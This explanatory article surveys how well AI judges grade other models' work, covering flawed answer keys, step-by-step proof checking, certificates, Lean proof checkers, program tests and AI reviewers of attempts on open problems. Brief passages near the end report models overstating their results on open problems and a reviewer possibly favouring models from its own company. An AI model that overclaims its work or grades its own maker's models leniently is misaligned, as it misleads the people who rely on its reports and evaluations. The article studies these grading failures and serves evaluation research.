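A key is less useful when the judge understands the physics but rejects an answer because of its form. One response calculated that a 100-metre soccer field is 9.361 yards longer than a 100-yard American football field. The textbook's answer is 9.4 yards, and all five judges gave the response zero. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same fault in automatic graders, such as one that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". A key that states the acceptable rounding and lists equivalent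 forms should prevent some of these wrong rejections.

The rise from nine to 12 unanimous false rejects is small enough to be chance. The prompt that included the solution also told the judges to be strict, so the solution itself may not have caused the rise.

### Who checks the key

Yeadon and colleagues also gave the judges false solutions, which DeepSeek-V3.2 produced by altering each official answer in a simple way, such as flipping its sign or multiplying it by ten. The average error rose to 31.6%, much worse than with no solution. On five questions worth several marks, all five judges gave zero to a response that human markers had given full marks, even though the response showed its working. Krumdick and colleagues had found that wrong references harmed older judges' grading in a similar way.

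Some older judges often didn't follow the answer key when it was wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the answer they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the correct key 98.5% of the time but a randomly swapped one only 49.8% of the time. GPT-5 followed the correct key 97.6% of the time and the swapped one 95.3% of the time.

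This stubbornness doesn't seem to make judges overrule a correct key on questions they answered wrongly. For questions each judge had failed, Lee and colleagues used first the true answer and then the judge's own wrong answer as the key, and the judge graded about equally well against both. Models are presumably less likely to stick to their wrong answers than to their right ones. The result is consistent with GPT-4o's good grading with human references on questions it could not solve.

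If newer judges follow answer keys more faithfully, they will also pass on more of the keys' errors. A judge that cannot solve a question cannot check its key, so a person with the right expertise has to, and errors are common enough to make this worthwhile. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors. Its own audit of 15 benchmark sets removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions, ranging from 0.6% to 18.2% of each set.

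Answer keys may well be worse for harder questions, which are the ones where a judge most needs a key. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which experts had written to be difficult for AI. It found that 668 passed without changes, 1,143 needed revision, and 689 remained uncertain.

Experts can start with the questions on which models disagree with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a manual review of every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 in a high-school statistics exam. This method misses any wrong key that the models also give as their answer. Asking the question's author for a full written solution can catch some of those. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), several contributors found mistakes in their own answers when they had to write out the derivation.

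If there is no time to write a key for every question, disagreement between judges can show which questions need one most. When the five physics judges marked without solutions, the 20% of questions on which their marks differed most contained 59% of the total error. If a person marked those questions, the judges' average error would be 6.5% on the rest, compared with 12.7% across all questions. The method worked less well on longer university exam questions and failed on essays, where disagreement did not predict the judges' errors.

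### Checking the steps

Without an answer key, a judge can still test a response that includes its reasoning by checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones. It may be able to do this even if it could not have produced the steps itself.

*Hard2Verify* is a demanding test of this ability. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier wrong step, and they labelled 58% of the steps correct.

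Twenty-nine models then judged every step. The table gives results for six of them, with plain accuracy calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 78% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 71% | 75% |
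| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 54% | 61% |
| Accepting every step | 100% | 0% | 50% | 58% |

Strong and weak judges differ almost entirely in how many errors they catch. The weak ones accept nearly everything. They also tend to be weaker solvers, and the researchers suggest that a judge may need some basic solving ability before it can check such work at all.

Judges often accepted claims that the solution had not fully justified. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B approved the step. Each line of such an argument can look reasonable, so the judge has to notice the missing justification.

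### Did the models check better than they solved?

Each of the three models that wrote the solutions judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* takes this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, and that a judge may not need to be as powerful as the model it grades.

The comparison is too easy to pass. Let *p* be the share of steps that are correct, *a* the share of correct steps that the judge accepts and *r* the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The share it judges correctly is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. This is greater than *p* whenever

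(1 − *p*)*r* > *p*(1 − *a*),

so the judge only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Across the whole benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B rejected about 79 wrong steps and 17 correct ones. Its accuracy of 61% therefore beats the 58% of steps that were correct, although it missed nine errors in ten.

Whole solutions provide better evidence. Only four of the 72 solutions Claude Sonnet 4 wrote were flawless. When it judged all 200 solutions, it accepted 41 of the 42 flawless ones and rejected 93 of the 158 flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. It could evidently recognise many good proofs that it could not have written. But when asked to find the first wrong step, it did so in only 41 of the flawed solutions, so it probably rejected some of them for the wrong reason.

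### Getting more out of step checks

The judges in *Hard2Verify* graded better when they reasoned for longer, and the small model gpt-oss-20B improved considerably. But taking the majority verdict of up to 16 short attempts brought almost no gain, perhaps because such brief reasoning missed the same errors each time.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Naik and colleagues found two common failures when small models graded Olympiad proofs. The judge sometimes repeated the flawed argument almost word for word and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing justification itself and then credited the proof with it. One of their prompts uses the second failure by telling the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was substantial.

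Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. Together, a set of 12 prompts found all but three, while the strictest prompt found 108. The model could therefore detect nearly all the errors, but not with any single prompt. The prompts were too harsh to use separately, wrongly rejecting up to 37% of correct proofs. For grading, they combined 12 calls and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, but required 12 times as many calls.

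Step checks may also help with research mathematics. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a judge that read each proof as a whole caught eight out of ten invalid ones, while a procedure that checked every step and every outside result the proof used caught all ten. The two proofs that the first judge missed were convincingly formatted but contained false mathematics of a kind the model did not know well. Two proofs are very little evidence, but they illustrate how a judge can follow the logic of a proof and still not know that a cited theorem is false.

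### Answers that come with a short check

The argument that checking is easier than solving is strongest when the response includes a certificate, a piece of evidence that a fixed procedure can test quickly. For example, no known practical method lets an ordinary computer find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but multiplying two proposed factors takes a fraction of a second. A judge with a calculator could grade every answer correctly without being able to solve any of these problems. The re-solving model does not apply here because the judge never needs an answer of its own.

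Certificates can also prove that an answer is the best possible. Suppose the task is to make 3*x* + 2*y* as large as possible, where *x* and *y* cannot be negative, *x* + *y* is at most 4 and *x* is at most 3. A response proposes *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, which gives 11. To show that nothing beats 11, it adds twice the first limit to the second:

2(*x* + *y*) + *x* = 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

The judge checks that the proposed values respect the limits and that the sum is right. It doesn't have to search for a better pair. Multipliers like the 2 and 1 used here exist for every problem of this type that has a best solution, including problems with millions of variables.

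But the response has to include the certificate. If it only gave 11 as the maximum, the judge would have to find the multipliers or solve the problem itself. A developer can avoid this by requiring the graded model to provide the certificate, and can have a program do the arithmetic.

Sometimes a judge can quickly check only one of the two possible answers. If a response gives a route through 50 cities and claims it is shorter than 1,000 km, the judge can add up the distances. If the response claims that no such route exists, no known kind of short proof works in every case.

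Many of the questions that AI judges grade have no certificate. To check a figure for the median efficiency of a type of solar cell, a judge needs the same hundreds of papers it would need to calculate the figure. A judge can check a bare historical fact only against a source. Essays have no stable standard to check against. In the physics study, five human markers' rankings of the essays were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.05, and none of the AI judges agreed with the combined human ranking significantly better than chance.

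Proofs in ordinary language fall somewhere in between. A grader can in principle check a complete proof without being able to solve the problem, but people and models leave out steps they consider obvious. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false intermediate claim can make a proof worthless with no visible sign, even if every later step is valid.

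### Proof checkers

A proof checker removes this uncertainty. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every inference. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if the argument is unfamiliar, so no AI judge has to decide whether the reasoning is sound.

Formal proofs have become a common way to establish AI results in mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and requires a formal proof for every solution.

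OpenAI's larger release in October 2026 had formal proofs for only part of its results. The company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts have computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so someone has to read the arguments in the remaining 400 or so. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors. A proof checker automatically rejects a step with the wrong sign.

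A person or an AI judge still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. A formal statement can accidentally have conditions that contradict each other, for example by requiring a number to be both odd and divisible by 4. Any conclusion then follows trivially, and the proof checker will accept the proof.

Real cases are harder to spot. In its simplest form, Vaught's conjecture is that the number of different countable structures satisfying a set of axioms is either countable or equal to the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis rules out any size in between, so anyone who assumes it can prove this form of the conjecture immediately. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, dropped the conjecture from its benchmark for this reason.

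The original question can also be unclear. Erdős Problem 728 was the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, and the solution has a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the version on the problem website was vague and that nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. Lean could verify the proof, but people had to decide whether the theorem was the right interpretation of the problem.

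Comparing two statements is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but the judge has to understand the definitions, and one that lacks the relevant background could miss a subtle difference. The judge or a script also has to confirm that the proof adds no new assumptions and contains no "sorry", the word Lean uses as a placeholder for a missing proof.

Even when a proof checker confirms a valid proof of the right statement, it does not show whether the result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI screening and then expert review on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The experts counted 13 as addressed, but for eight of those the system had found an existing solution in the literature.

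### Program tests

Tests do a similar job for code. They run a program and compare its output with the expected output, so a judge doesn't have to predict the program's behaviour by reading it. But tests cover only the inputs someone chose. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will all pass about 37% of the time.

Some well-known benchmarks have had weak tests. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites work that used additional tests to show that SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks, had accepted wrong code changes. Test-based tasks need maintenance, as answer keys do. *Jais 3* notes that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line work, were revised between two versions in 2026.

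A judge can help by looking for inputs that the tests missed. If it suggests one on which the program might fail, running the program shows whether it does, provided someone knows the correct output. The judge then only has to find a good test, and a wrong guess does little harm.

### AI reviewers on open problems

Open problems have no answer key, and many attempts at them come without a formal proof. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) relied on AI reviewers for 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. They chose problems whose solutions should be comparatively easy to check. Seven models attempted each problem, and four models reviewed all 574 attempts.

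Each reviewer first listed what a solution would have to establish, then checked the assumptions, the decisive steps and any supporting calculations, some of which it could repeat. It was instructed not to fill in missing arguments, the habit that misled the judges of Olympiad proofs. It could call the problem solved, partly solved or unsolved, or report that it had too little evidence to decide. The table shows how many of the 82 problems each reviewer considered solved.

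| Model that attempted the problems | GPT-5.6 Sol as reviewer | Kimi K3 as reviewer | GLM-5.3 as reviewer | Qwen3.8-Max as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Two smaller models, combined | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All four reviewers ranked Astra first, but they disagreed about which problems it had solved. All four accepted eight of its solutions, and one to three reviewers accepted each of another seven. The reviewers differed even more on whether a model had overstated its results. Kimi K3 found overclaims in 16 of Qwen3.8-Max's 82 attempts, and GLM-5.3 found them in 61.

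OpenAI's two models wrote 22 (73%) of the 30 attempts that OpenAI's reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, considered solved. For the other three reviewers, the share was between 37% and 42%. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been lenient towards models from its own company, as other judges have been. Or it may have been better at recognising good arguments and stricter with bad ones. Nobody has the true verdicts that would settle this.

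The reviews do include apparent cases of judges accepting solutions they could not produce. One problem concerns networks in which every point has the same number of links, and a classic estimate of how many ways the links can be given directions so that each point has as many pointing in as out. The problem is to determine whether the estimate becomes accurate as the number of links per point grows, whatever the size of the network. All four reviewers accepted Astra's proof that it does, although by Qwen3.8-Max's assessment, none of them had solved the problem in its own attempt.

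Agreement among the four reviewers would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Suppose 5% of attempts are correct, and each reviewer accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. A "solved" verdict from one reviewer is then right only about half the time. If the four make mistakes independently, a unanimous "solved" verdict is almost certainly right. But if 2% of the wrong attempts are persuasive enough to fool all four, a unanimous "solved" verdict is right only about 63% of the time. Judges from different companies share many errors, so the second case is a serious possibility.

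Checking one calculation against another does not always expose a mistake, because both can contain it. On one counting problem, Kimi K3 checked its program against a separate brute-force count, and the two agreed because both used the same wrong definition. An independent mathematical identity revealed the error.

No experts have checked the reviews. Li and colleagues state that these are model judgments and that agreement between reviewers does not establish their false accept or false reject rates. They recommend that specialists grade a sample without seeing the AI verdicts, and that the sample include attempts every reviewer rejected. Otherwise, a correct solution that all four models failed to recognise would go unnoticed.
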